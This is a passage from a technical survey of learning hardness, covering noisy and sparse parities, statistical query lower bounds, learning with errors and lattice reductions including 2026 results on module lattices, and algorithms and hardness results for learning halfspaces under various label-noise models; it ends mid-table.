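Sparse parities have fewer candidate sets to search. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are 2.6 × 10^23, and the formula above gives about 730 noisy examples. Without noise, a learner can build S from two halves, A and B, of k/2 variables each. The parity of A on the sample must equal the parity of B plus the label, so the learner can sort the roughly n^(k/2) lists of values and look for two that match. With noise, the two lists agree only somewhat more often than chance, and comparing all pairs takes about n^k steps again. In 2012 Gregory Valiant (not the Leslie Valiant of the PAC model) used fast matrix multiplication to find the correlated pair in about n^(0.8k) steps, for any fixed noise rate below one half. At n = 1,000 and k = 10, this is no faster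 than checking every candidate set, because n^(0.8k) is 10^24. For a million variables and the same k, it takes about 10^48 steps, compared with 3 × 10^53 candidate sets.

The exponent still grows in proportion to k, which matters for other learning problems too. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proved in 2006 that an efficient algorithm for noisy parities on about log n bits would give an efficient learner for DNF formulas on uniform inputs. One of the hardness proofs for learning a single ReLU also starts from sparse parity.

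### Learning from averages only

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in 1993 to explain which learning algorithms tolerate random label noise. A statistical query (SQ) learner chooses a function g(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ. Instead of examples, it receives some number within τ of the true average of g over the distribution of labelled examples. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, each with τ at least one over a polynomial. A learner with access to examples can answer each query by averaging g over roughly 1/τ² of them, so every efficient SQ learner can be converted into an efficient ordinary learner. The converted learner can also correct for label noise at a known rate η, because noise shrinks the part of an average that depends on the labels by a known factor, 1 − 2η.

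No efficient statistical query (SQ) learner exists for parities, even when the labels have no noise. The proof uses only the fact that different parities are uncorrelated, so it does not depend on whether P equals NP.

Let the inputs be uniform, and write labels as +1 and −1, so that the parity of S becomes a function χ_S with values ±1. Two different parities agree on half of the inputs, so the average of χ_S·χ_T is 0. Any query g can be split into

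g(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x),

where a(x) is half the sum of g(x, 1) and g(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. If the target is χ_S, the true answer is the average of a plus the average of b·χ_S. Only the second term depends on the target.

We can treat functions on the n-bit strings as vectors, where the inner product of two functions is the average of their product. The parities are then 2^n perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the average of b·χ_S is the coordinate of b in the direction χ_S. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squares of these coordinates add up to at most the squared length of b, which is at most 1. So b has a coordinate larger than τ in absolute value for at most 1/τ² parities.

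Suppose now that the reply to every query is simply the average of a. This reply is within the tolerance unless the target is one of those 1/τ² parities. After t queries, the learner has eliminated at most t/τ² parities. For all the others it has received the same replies, so it outputs the same hypothesis h. By the same Pythagorean argument, h can have error below 1/2 − γ on at most 1/(4γ²) of them. The learner therefore fails on some parity unless

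t ≥ τ²·(2^n − 1/(4γ²)).

With n = 100, τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, a statistical query (SQ) learner needs more than 10^24 queries to do 1% better than a coin flip. A randomised SQ learner does no better, which can be shown by choosing the target at random. Gaussian elimination needs only 110 noise-free examples.

This argument depends on how many nearly uncorrelated functions a class contains, a number known as its SQ dimension. For parities it is 2^n, while the VC dimension is n. The argument also applies to classes that contain sparse parities. A decision tree that reads log₂ n bits has n leaves and can compute their parity, so the class of small decision trees contains n^(log n) uncorrelated functions, up to a constant in the exponent, as does the class of small DNF formulas. As Blum notes in his lecture, these bounds assume a restriction on how the learner interacts with the data but hold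 for any form of hypothesis.

Many familiar methods fit the model because they work from averages or have versions that do. These include boosting, the usual ways of growing decision trees, principal component analysis and the method of moments. Gradient descent also fits when each gradient is an average over many examples and the method doesn't depend on digits finer than the sampling error. Without these conditions, it may not fit. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that stochastic gradient descent on single examples, with precise enough arithmetic and a specially designed network, can simulate any efficient learner.

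Gaussian elimination lies outside the SQ model because it combines the exact labels of individual examples. An SQ lower bound therefore does not apply to all algorithms, and parities with clean labels are the standard proof. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman showed that SQ lower bounds do not even cover every noise-tolerant algorithm. When the parity uses only the first k = log n·log log n bits, their method tolerates noise and takes time 2^(O(k/log k)), which is polynomial in n. An SQ learner needs about 2^k queries, which is more than any polynomial in n.

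### Learning with errors

Oded Regev introduced the problem of learning with errors (LWE) in 2005. It replaces bits with the numbers 0, 1, …, q − 1, and it adds a small error to every label in place of an occasional flip. For a secret vector s of n such numbers, each example consists of a uniformly random vector x and the label

y = s·x + z (mod q),

where the error z comes from a rounded Gaussian distribution that is narrow compared with q. With q = 17, s = (3, 5) and x = (4, 9), for example, s·x is 57, which leaves 6 on division by 17, and an error of 1 makes the label 7. The task is to tell such examples from examples whose labels are uniformly random.

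A small sample is again enough. Suppose q is about n² and the errors are about √n. A wrong secret fits one example with probability around n^(−1.5), and there are n^(2n) secrets, so slightly more than 4n/3 examples are enough to identify the correct one. But the known algorithms take time exponential in n for parameters in this range.

If LWE is hard, then learning is hard, by the same argument as for pseudorandom functions. Suppose a reduction turns the labels y into yes/no labels that some concept in a class predicts better than chance. Then an efficient learner for that class can be used to distinguish LWE examples from random ones. The difficulty is finding a simple concept that predicts the labels better than chance.

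For this purpose, inputs that are whole numbers modulo q are awkward, since much of learning theory concerns Gaussian inputs. In continuous LWE, x is a standard Gaussian vector in n dimensions, w is a secret direction of length 1, and the label is

y = γ·(w·x) + e (mod 1),

with a small Gaussian error e. Geometrically, the secret direction cuts space into parallel layers of thickness 1/γ, and y gives the position of x within its layer. The alternative is again a label that is uniform and unrelated to x. When γ is large the layers are thin, and any average over a region much thicker than a layer shows nothing. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, credit two earlier groups with proving that continuous LWE is as hard as LWE for suitable parameters, and they build their own results for halfspaces on it.

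The noise is essential, as it was for parities. If e is 0 or exponentially small, the LLL algorithm, a method for finding fairly short vectors in lattices, recovers w in polynomial time. SQ lower bounds don't cover this algorithm either.

### From random equations to the hardest lattices

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n independent vectors in n-dimensional space. In the plane, its points are the corners of a tiling by identical parallelograms. When n is large, finding the nonzero lattice point closest to the origin from these vectors is hard, and so is even estimating its distance to within a factor polynomial in n. The best known algorithms for the estimate take exponential time, even on quantum computers.

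Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for making this estimate on every lattice. If the errors have typical size αq, with αq at least 2√n, the estimate is correct to within a factor of about n/α. In the example above, with q = n² and errors of typical size 2√n, the factor is around n^2.5.

The reduction works with random lattice points that follow a Gaussian distribution around the origin. Very spread-out points are easy to generate. A round then has two steps:

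1. Take a point close to the dual lattice (a companion lattice whose points have whole-number inner products with those of the original). Its inner products with the random lattice points are nearly whole numbers, and they become LWE examples whose secret encodes the nearest dual lattice point. The LWE algorithm finds that secret.
2. A quantum computer uses this ability to find nearest points to generate new random points of the original lattice, with a distribution at most half as wide.

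Each round shrinks the width of the distribution by a factor of about αq/√n, so after enough rounds the random points are short vectors. The proof needs the condition on the errors to make this factor greater than one. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge found a subexponential algorithm for errors sufficiently smaller than √n, so the condition isn't just a weakness of the proof.

A reduction of this kind is strong evidence for two reasons. First, cryptography and learning need problems that are hard on random instances, not just on a few. RSA, for instance, requires choosing N with care, since half of all random numbers are even, and no theorem proves that the usual way of choosing N gives hard instances. Regev's theorem justifies using random LWE instances, because if they were easy, no hard lattices would exist. Second, an attack on LWE with these parameters would yield an algorithm for general lattices,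 which mathematicians and cryptographers have sought for decades without success.

The guarantee still falls short of NP-hardness. Estimating the shortest vector within a factor of √n or more is NP-hard only if NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe, so LWE does not get around the barrier of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao. Any such guarantee also depends on the worst-case problem being hard. Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Regev proved a similar theorem in 2012 for ring-LWE, a more efficient variant, based on the hardness of problems on a special family called ideal lattices. According to the cr.yp.to blog (June 2026), attacks have weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now recommend them as a foundation.

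### The lattice results of November 2026

In plain LWE, a system of n equations in n unknowns has n² random coefficients. Ring-LWE generates such a system from only n random numbers. Each row is the previous one shifted by one place, with the sign changed on the entry that wraps around. Module-LWE puts k such blocks side by side, where the block size n is called the degree and k is called the rank. The US post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use module lattices because their keys are shorter than those of plain LWE.

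On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that exploits this repetition. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, for certain module lattices, as

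n^(poly(k)·log n),

where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. For fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, n^(O(log n)), where cryptographers had expected exponential growth. In practice the attack is useless for now. It would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even on the smallest versions of the two standards. These keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank for more security, while the speed-up appears as the degree grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, puts the theoretical point simply: at extremely large degree, a structured lattice of this kind is easier to break than a generic lattice of similar size.

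Plain LWE, which the hardness results for learning rely on, is not affected. Anthropic reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG says that other findings in the same collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and it considers the collection as a whole "meaningful evidence" for their security. On the day of the announcement, before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that he expected cryptographers to fall back on generic LWE, which was "apparently still standing".

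The attack doesn't simply carry over to ordinary lattices, because an ordinary lattice in n dimensions is a module lattice of degree 1 and rank n, and the attack slows down sharply as the rank grows. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later addition by Aaronson pointing out that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. For an ordinary lattice, that is no improvement on the known methods. The development to watch for is a better dependence on the rank. It would matter even for classical learners, because Regev's reduction is quantum. If quantum computers could solve the worst-case lattice problems, the reduction would no longer be evidence that LWE is hard for any learner, classical or quantum. Later classical reductions would still be evidence that it is hard for classical learners, but they have weaker parameters.

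Classical algorithms for plain LWE improved in 2026, though not in the range where Regev's theorem gives the strongest evidence of hardness. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) solves LWE in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) when q is polynomial and the errors grow more slowly than any power of n, or when the errors are polynomial but q is larger than any polynomial. Neither case combines a polynomial q with errors of √n or more. A follow-up, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026), extends the approach to structured lattices with small errors. The refutation of ETH has led to further attacks of this type. Smart (2026) applies the new SAT methods to ring-LWE with secrets made of 0s and 1s in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, using a derivation that ChatGPT wrote at his prompting.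 The running time is subexponential if the logarithm of the errors' range grows more slowly than √(log n), a stricter limit than in Hu's first case.

These algorithms limit what a hardness theorem can assume. Huang and Juba need to assume that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0, which is stronger than assuming that no polynomial-time algorithm does. Hu's algorithm takes longer than 2^(n^(1−c)) for every c once n is large, so it doesn't contradict the assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with a hypothesis of the same form for 3-SAT. Both hypotheses allow algorithms that reduce the exponent by a logarithmic factor, but not algorithms that reduce it to a smaller power of n.

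## Halfspaces with clean, randomly flipped and arbitrarily wrong labels

Halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, so about n/ε² examples are enough in principle, however the labels are generated. The computation time needed depends on how the wrong labels arise. In the table, the inputs may come from any distribution, and OPT is the fraction of labels that the best halfspace gets wrong.

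| Labels | Error that efficient learners reach | Error believed out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | ε | none |
| Each flipped with the same probability η | η + ε, which is OPT + ε | none |
| Flipped with a probability that varies by input, up to η | η + ε, even if OPT is far smaller | below a constant times η |
| Wrong in any pattern | below 1/2 only if OPT is at most about (log n)/n | noticeably below 1/2, even for small OPT |

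### Clean labels

Linear programming finds a halfspace that fits clean labels in time polynomial in n, in the number of examples and in the number of bits in each coordinate. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is an older and simpler method. It uses the labels +1 and −1, and every input gets an extra coordinate equal to 1 if the halfspace needs an offset. The perceptron starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples repeatedly. Whenever y(w·x) ≤ 0 for an example (x, y), it counts a mistake and replaces w by w + yx. It stops after a full pass without a mistake.

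The number of mistakes depends on the margin. Suppose every input has length at most R, and some vector w* of length 1 satisfies y(w*·x) ≥ γ for every example. Each mistake then raises w·w* by at least γ. It raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the cross term 2y(w·x) is not positive. After k mistakes,

kγ ≤ w·w* ≤ |w| ≤ R√k,

so k is at most (R/γ)². The dimension n doesn't appear in this bound, which Albert Novikoff proved in 1962.

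For example, let the input (0, 1) have label +1 and the input (1, 1) have label −1. The perceptron makes five mistakes:

| Mistake on | New w |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−2, 1) |

The last w labels both inputs correctly. R² = 2 and the best possible margin has γ² = 1/5, so the bound is ten mistakes.

If we replace (1, 1) with (s, 1) for a small s, the perceptron alternates between the two examples until it has made more than 1/s² mistakes on the second. For s = 0.1 it makes 203 mistakes in all, against a bound of 405. For s = 2^(−30), which takes only 30 bits to write down, it makes about 2.3 × 10^18 mistakes, which would take 73 years at a billion updates a second. The perceptron's running time can thus be exponential in the length of the input, even in the plane. Linear programming has only two inequalities to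 solve, w₂ > 0 and s·w₁ + w₂ < 0.

On bit strings of length n, the perceptron can make a number of mistakes exponential in n. Let the label be +1 if the last 1 in the string is at an odd position, and −1 if it is at an even position or there is no 1. This rule is a halfspace, but its whole-number weights must grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, and 101 suitably chosen examples of length 100 force a weight above 10^20. Since each mistake changes a weight by at most 1, the perceptron makes more than 10^20 mistakes before it fits these examples. John Dunagan and Santosh Vempala later found a version that runs in polynomial time by rescaling the space as it goes.

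### Labels flipped at a fixed rate

Suppose each label is flipped independently with the same probability η, below 1/2. Linear programming then fails, and the perceptron never converges. This noise seems to make parities hard to learn, but halfspaces remain easy because a learner can find them from averages, which it can correct for noise at a fixed rate.

A version of the perceptron can learn from randomly flipped labels. Let f(x) be the true label and s(x) the sign of w·x. The learner can add to w the average of f(x)·x over all inputs, counting correctly classified inputs as zero, instead of updating on one mistake at a time. Since f(x) − s(x) is 2f(x) on misclassified inputs and 0 elsewhere, this average equals half the difference between the average of f(x)·x and the average of s(x)·x. The second average doesn't involve labels. The first is the average of y·x over the noisy examples,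 divided by 1 − 2η, where y is the observed label and η is the probability that a label is flipped. A learner that doesn't know η can try many values and test the results on fresh data.

If the margin is large, the argument behind Novikoff's bound still works for these averaged updates. Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala removed the need for a margin in 1996. Their algorithm first discards outliers, which are inputs that extend much further in some direction than the average input. It then rescales the rest so that every hyperplane through the origin has a reasonable share of the inputs at a reasonable distance from it. The learner classifies the inputs far from its hyperplane and handles the others in further rounds. Its hypothesis is therefore a list of halfspaces, but a year later Edith Cohen gave an efficient algorithm that outputs a single halfspace.

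### Flip rates that vary from input to input

People who label data make more mistakes on some cases than on others. Under Massart noise, the label of x is flipped with an unknown probability η(x) that is at most a known bound η. On average, this produces no more wrong labels than flipping every label at rate η. But correcting by 1 − 2η no longer works, because the factor is now 1 − 2η(x), which varies with x.

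Robert Sloan asked in 1988 whether efficient learning is possible under an equivalent kind of noise. For three decades, nobody knew an efficient way to get the error down to 49% when η was 1%, even when the target was just an OR of variables. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave an algorithm that reaches error η + ε in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019).

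Their algorithm measures how well w does with a loss that depends on the distance t = |w·x|. With λ slightly above η, each misclassified example adds (1 − λ)t to the loss, and each correctly classified one subtracts λt. If w disagrees with the label of x with probability err(x), the expected loss at x is

err(x)·(1 − λ)t − (1 − err(x))·λt = (err(x) − λ)·t.

The target has err(x) = η(x), which is below λ, so its average loss is negative. The loss is convex in w, so gradient descent finds some w whose average loss is also negative. This w may classify most inputs badly, but for some threshold T it must have error below λ on the inputs with |w·x| ≥ T. Otherwise its error would be at least λ beyond every threshold, and summing over all thresholds would give an average loss of zero or more.

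The algorithm therefore repeats three steps until only a fraction ε of the inputs remains:

1. Minimise the loss on the remaining inputs to get w.
2. Find the threshold T beyond which w has the smallest error, among thresholds that leave a reasonable number of inputs beyond them.
3. Label the inputs beyond T by the sign of w·x, and set them aside.

Without a margin, the algorithm also discards outliers, as Blum and his co-authors did. The proof assumes about n³b³/ε⁵ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where b is the number of bits in each example. With n = 100, b = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, that is about 3 × 10^21, compared with 40,000 for n/ε². Later algorithms removed the dependence on b and output a single halfspace.

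An error of η can be far from the best possible. If labels are flipped 10% of the time on 1% of the inputs and never elsewhere, OPT is 0.1%, but the algorithm guarantees only about 10%. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, showed that no efficient learner can do much better in general, assuming, as Huang and Juba do, that LWE takes nearly exponential time. Even when OPT is as small as 2^(−(log n)^(1−c)), for any constant c between 0 and 1, efficient learners cannot get below a constant times η. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) had already proved the same for statistical query learners, and a later lower bound for such learners matches the algorithm's error of η exactly. Hardness results like these cannot allow a much smaller OPT, because when OPT is much smaller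 than ε/n, a sample of about n/ε examples probably contains no wrong labels, and linear programming succeeds.

### Arbitrary errors and the search for a good halfspace

In agnostic learning, wrong labels can follow any pattern. David Johnson and Franco Preparata showed in 1978 that finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. An approximate answer could still be easier to find. Before 2006, the strongest result showed only that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that gets more than 84/85 as many examples right as the best one.

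*New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) shows that, for every constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples correctly, even if some halfspace labels a fraction 1 − ε correctly. This is nearly as strong as possible, since either "always +1" or "always −1" gets at least half right. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved the same result independently, and their proof applies even when the inputs are bit strings. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) shows that the problem remains NP-hard even if a single AND of literals labels a fraction 1 − ε of the examples correctly.

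Feldman and his co-authors first show that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems of linear equations over the real numbers in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems in which every assignment violates nearly all of them. To widen a small gap into this one, they repeatedly combine equations into larger ones, so that an assignment that violates a modest share of the old equations violates most of the new ones. They must also ensure that the two sides of each violated equation differ by a clear margin.

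Turning an equation into examples is then simple, at least for halfspaces without an offset. Take z₁ + z₂ = 3, and let the halfspace have weights z₁, z₂ and w₀, where w₀ plays the part of the number 1. Use two examples:

- (1, 1, −2.9) with label +1, which is correct when z₁ + z₂ > 2.9·w₀;
- (1, 1, −3.1) with label −1, which is correct when z₁ + z₂ < 3.1·w₀.

If w₀ is positive, we can rescale the weights so that it equals 1. The halfspace then gets both examples right if z₁ + z₂ is within 0.1 of 3, and exactly one right otherwise. If w₀ is zero or negative, the halfspace can't get both right. So its accuracy is at most one half plus half the share of equations that its weights satisfy to within 0.1. An assignment that satisfies nearly all the equations gives a halfspace with accuracy close to 1. If every assignment misses nearly all of them by more than 0.1, no halfspace does much better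 than 1/2.

### Answering with a polynomial

A learner might do better with a richer form of answer, as with three-term DNFs. A natural choice is a polynomial threshold function of degree k, which labels x by the sign of a polynomial of degree k. Support vector machines with a polynomial kernel output functions of this type. Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010), in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions*, proved two theorems about them:

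- It is NP-hard to find a degree-2 threshold function that is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε, even if a halfspace is right on 1 − ε.
- For every constant k, no efficient algorithm finds a degree-k threshold function that is right on 1/2 + ε, even if another one of degree k is right on 1 − ε. This theorem assumed the Unique Games Conjecture.

The Unique Games problem asks for an assignment of one of q symbols to each vertex of a graph. Each edge has a permutation that determines, for each symbol at one end, the only symbol allowed at the other. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that for large enough q it is NP-hard to tell whether some assignment satisfies nearly all the edges or every assignment satisfies only a tiny fraction.

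Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and their co-authors illustrate their method with a new proof for ordinary halfspaces. Each input has a block of q coordinates for every vertex, with one coordinate per symbol. Each example belongs to an edge between vertices u and v, and is zero outside their two blocks. Suppose the edge requires u and v to have equal symbols. Both blocks then receive the same q random Gaussian numbers. Each coordinate in u's block receives additional Gaussian noise with small probability ε. Finally, every coordinate in u's block is shifted by a tiny amount, up if the label is +1 and down if it is −1.

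If an assignment gives u and v the same symbol, the halfspace with weight +1 on that symbol's coordinate for u and −1 on its coordinate for v is right with probability at least 1 − ε. The shared Gaussian numbers cancel, leaving only the shift unless the extra noise hits that coordinate. Conversely, the shift is so small that any leftover random term outweighs it, so a halfspace that does noticeably better than a coin flip must have nearly opposite weights in the two blocks. It must also have only a few large weights, since otherwise the extra noise would hit one of them. Picking symbols at random from those with large weights then gives an assignment that satisfies a fair share of the edges.

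The Unique Games Conjecture is now a theorem. The *OpenAI Math Collection* contains a proof, dated 23 September 2026, that reduces 3-SAT to Unique Games in deterministic polynomial time, and it comes with a formalisation in Lean. The second theorem therefore needs only P ≠ NP. This already followed from *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket, 2017), which showed that for every constant k, it is NP-hard to find a degree-k threshold function that is right on 1/2 + ε of the examples, even if a halfspace is right on 1 − ε of them. Every halfspace is also a degree-k threshold function, so this result implies the 2010 theorem.

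Bhattacharyya and his co-authors also rule out any function of a constant number of such threshold functions. Ghoshal and Saket's *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (2019) shows that it is NP-hard to do better than chance with any function of a constant number of halfspaces, even when an AND of literals fits nearly all the examples. Such functions include neural networks with a fixed number of threshold neurons in the first layer.

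### Hardness for every form of hypothesis

None of these NP-hardness results covers improper learners, which may output a hypothesis of any form, for the reasons that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao gave. Until 2015, the hardness results for improper learners relied on cryptographic and average-case assumptions and ruled out only coming within ε of OPT. They left open whether an efficient learner could always achieve error at most 1.001 times OPT.

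Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, showed that for every constant η > 0, no efficient learner can guarantee an error even one over a polynomial below 1/2, although some halfspace has error at most η. The theorem rests on an assumption about random K-XOR formulas, in which each constraint requires the product of K literals with values ±1 to equal 1. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random constraints from ones where some assignment satisfies nearly all, or at least a constant fraction above one half. The assumption covers formulas with up to n^(c·√K·log K) constraints for some constant c, while the best known algorithms need about n^(K/2).

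As in the reduction for sparse halfspaces, each constraint becomes an example, and coin flips make the labels of random constraints independent of the inputs. Here a flip reverses one literal along with the label. The learner's hypothesis can be written in polynomially many bits. When the constraints are random and there are enough examples, no hypothesis that short agrees with noticeably more than half of the labels. If a good assignment exists, the product of the K literals under that assignment predicts most of the labels.

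A product of K signs is a parity, which a halfspace cannot compute directly. But the parity depends only on the sum of the signs, and for random signs this sum is rarely much larger than √K in absolute value. A polynomial of degree about √K·log K can match the parity at all the likely values of the sum. For K = 10,000, degree 460 is enough for all but about four in a million sign patterns. The reduction gives the learner all products of coordinates up to this degree as new features, and the polynomial's sign is a halfspace over these features. Before doing so, the reduction checks that small sets of literals occur roughly as often as they should in a random formula, to ensure that the sums are rarely too large for the polynomial to match the parity.

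There are then about n^(√K·log K) features. In a simplified version of the proof that assumes hardness with n^(K/4) constraints, the number of examples is the number of features raised to the power √K/(4 log K). This exponent grows without limit as K increases, so the theorem covers learners that use any polynomial number of examples. For halfspaces on sparse inputs, by contrast, a learner could avoid the lower bound by using more data.

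A large margin doesn't help either. Daniely's theorem still holds when nearly all examples lie far enough from the best halfspace's boundary that the perceptron would learn quickly from clean labels. He also proves a version for statistical query learners that needs no computational hardness assumption.

Assumptions about random formulas can turn out to be false. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz had earlier based hardness results on a more general assumption of this kind, which Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer refuted about a year later. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2023) reaches the same conclusion as Daniely by assuming instead that lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Under that assumption, no efficient learner achieves error noticeably below 1/2, even if OPT is as small as 2^(−(log N)^(1−c)), where N is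 the number of features and c is any constant between 0 and 1.

Tiegel starts from continuous LWE in n dimensions, with secret direction w and layers of thickness 1/γ, where γ is about 2√n. Tiegel keeps only the examples near the start or the middle of a layer. Those near the start lie on thin, evenly spaced slabs and get the label +1, while those near the middle lie on slabs halfway between these and get −1. An algorithm that could predict these labels better than chance could tell continuous LWE from random data.

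A polynomial in w·x of degree about ℓ can change sign between neighbouring slabs and so get the labels right on about ℓ slabs around the origin. The Gaussian distribution puts only about e^(−ℓ²/γ²) of the probability further out, which bounds the error. Treating every product of up to ℓ coordinates as a feature again turns the polynomial into a halfspace, now in dimension N of about n^ℓ. For a small error, ℓ must exceed γ, so N is at least about n^(√n). The proof therefore needs LWE to take much longer than 2^(√n), and an algorithm that solved LWE in that time would break the argument even though its running time was far from polynomial.

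In Tiegel's construction, the polynomial is wrong about every example on half of the outer slabs, which Massart noise doesn't allow. Diakonikolas, Kane and their co-authors, who worked independently of Tiegel, choose the slabs so that wrong labels are a minority at every point. The noise in LWE blurs the edges of the slabs and creates small regions where both labels are equally likely. They remove these regions by cutting the affected intervals out of the negative examples.

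### Hinge loss and other convex substitutes

In practice, few learners try to minimise the number of mistakes directly. They minimise a convex function of the weights that stands in for it, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines,

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

Gradient descent can minimize a convex function efficiently. The theorems of Daniely and Tiegel therefore imply that, if their assumptions hold, the minimum is sometimes a bad classifier, whatever convex function the learner uses.

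A small example on the number line shows how this happens. Suppose 49% of the examples are at 0.01 with label +1 and 49% are at −0.01 with label −1. The other 2% are far away and wrongly labelled, with 1% at 1 labelled −1 and 1% at −1 labelled +1. The halfspace x ≥ 0 has error 2%. But the average hinge loss of wx + b is smallest at w = −1 and b = 0, where it is about 0.99, and the resulting halfspace, x ≤ 0, has error 98%. With w = 1 and b = 0, the average loss is about 1.01. A larger w would reduce the loss on the nearby points, but would increase the loss on the distant ones by more. A convex loss has to keep growing as a misclassified point gets farther from the boundary, even though the point still counts as only one mistake.

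Clipping the loss for distant points would solve this problem, but the clipped loss would not be convex. Rescaling the inputs to equal length would also work here, though not in general. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos proved that for every decreasing convex loss, there is a distribution on two points in the unit disc, with Massart noise and margin γ, for which minimising the loss gives an error of at least the smaller of η/(8γ) and 1/2. With η = 1% and γ = 1/400, the error is at least 1/2, which is no better than a coin flip. If the flip rate is fixed and the margin is large, a suitable convex loss works, because the expected effect of the noise is known in advance.

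Their own algorithm uses a convex loss, but trusts the result only far from the hyperplane and then starts again on the remaining inputs. They show that this method cannot get the error below a constant times η with any convex loss.

Huang and Juba cite a proof that, even when the inputs are Gaussian, minimising a convex loss cannot guarantee an error within a constant factor of OPT. In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues achieve a constant factor for Gaussian inputs by running gradient descent on a non-convex loss.

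## Halfspaces when the inputs are Gaussian

The hardness proofs for arbitrary label errors in the previous section use specially constructed inputs, such as thin slabs expanded into long lists of features. Suppose instead that the inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution, in which the n coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The labels may still be wrong in any pattern. About n/ε² examples are still enough in principle. Efficient learners could do little better than random guessing on arbitrary inputs, but on Gaussian inputs they can come within any fixed ε of OPT in polynomial time. However, the exponent of n in the running time grows as 1/ε², and there is strong evidence that no algorithm can do much better.

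Gaussian inputs help because w·x has the same bell-shaped distribution for every w of length 1. Many questions about halfspaces in n dimensions therefore become questions about a step function of a single Gaussian variable.

### Fitting a polynomial and thresholding it

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, introduced the standard algorithm, polynomial regression. With labels +1 and −1, it has two steps:

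1. Among all polynomials p of degree at most k, find one with the smallest average value of |p(x) − y| on the sample.
2. Find the threshold t between −1 and 1 for which sign(p(x) − t) makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, and output that function.

Step 1 is a linear program because p(x) depends linearly on the coefficients of p. The output is a polynomial threshold function, so the learner is improper.

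To see why this works, imagine choosing t at random between −1 and 1. The function sign(p(x) − t) gets an example wrong only if t falls between p(x) and y, which happens with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. On average, then, the share of mistakes is at most half the average of |p(x) − y|, and the best t does at least as well. Now let c be the best halfspace, and suppose some polynomial p* of degree k is within ε of c on average. Since p fits the labels at least as well as p* does,

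average |p − y| ≤ average |p* − y| ≤ average |c − y| + average |p* − c| ≤ 2·OPT + ε.

The last step holds because c and y differ by 2 on a fraction OPT of the examples and agree on the rest. Half of the total is OPT + ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for sampling error.

Least squares would be easier to compute, but a single wrong label can change the loss much more. Flipping y changes (p(x) − y)² by 4|p(x)|, which is unbounded, but changes |p(x) − y| by at most 2. With squares, the same kind of argument guarantees an error only within a constant factor of OPT.

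### How high the degree must be

The running time depends on the degree k. A polynomial of degree k in the variable w·x is also a polynomial of degree k in x, so it is enough to approximate a step function of one Gaussian variable. Roughly, a polynomial of degree k that stays moderate where the Gaussian has most of its probability needs a distance of about 1/√k to rise from −1 to +1. It differs substantially from the step function on a strip of about that width, so its average error is about 1/√k. An average error of ε therefore requires a degree of about 1/ε².

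Kalai and his co-authors used a degree of 1/ε⁴ because they bounded the mean squared error. This error is also about 1/√k, but their proof requires it to be as small as ε². A later construction by Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Jelani Nelson bounds the absolute error directly, which reduces the degree to 1/ε².

A polynomial of degree k in n variables has binom(n + k, k) coefficients, which is at most about n^k when n is large. This gives a running time of n^(O(1/ε²)). For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, if the unknown constant in the degree is 1:

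| n = 100, ε = 0.1 | Number |
|---|---|
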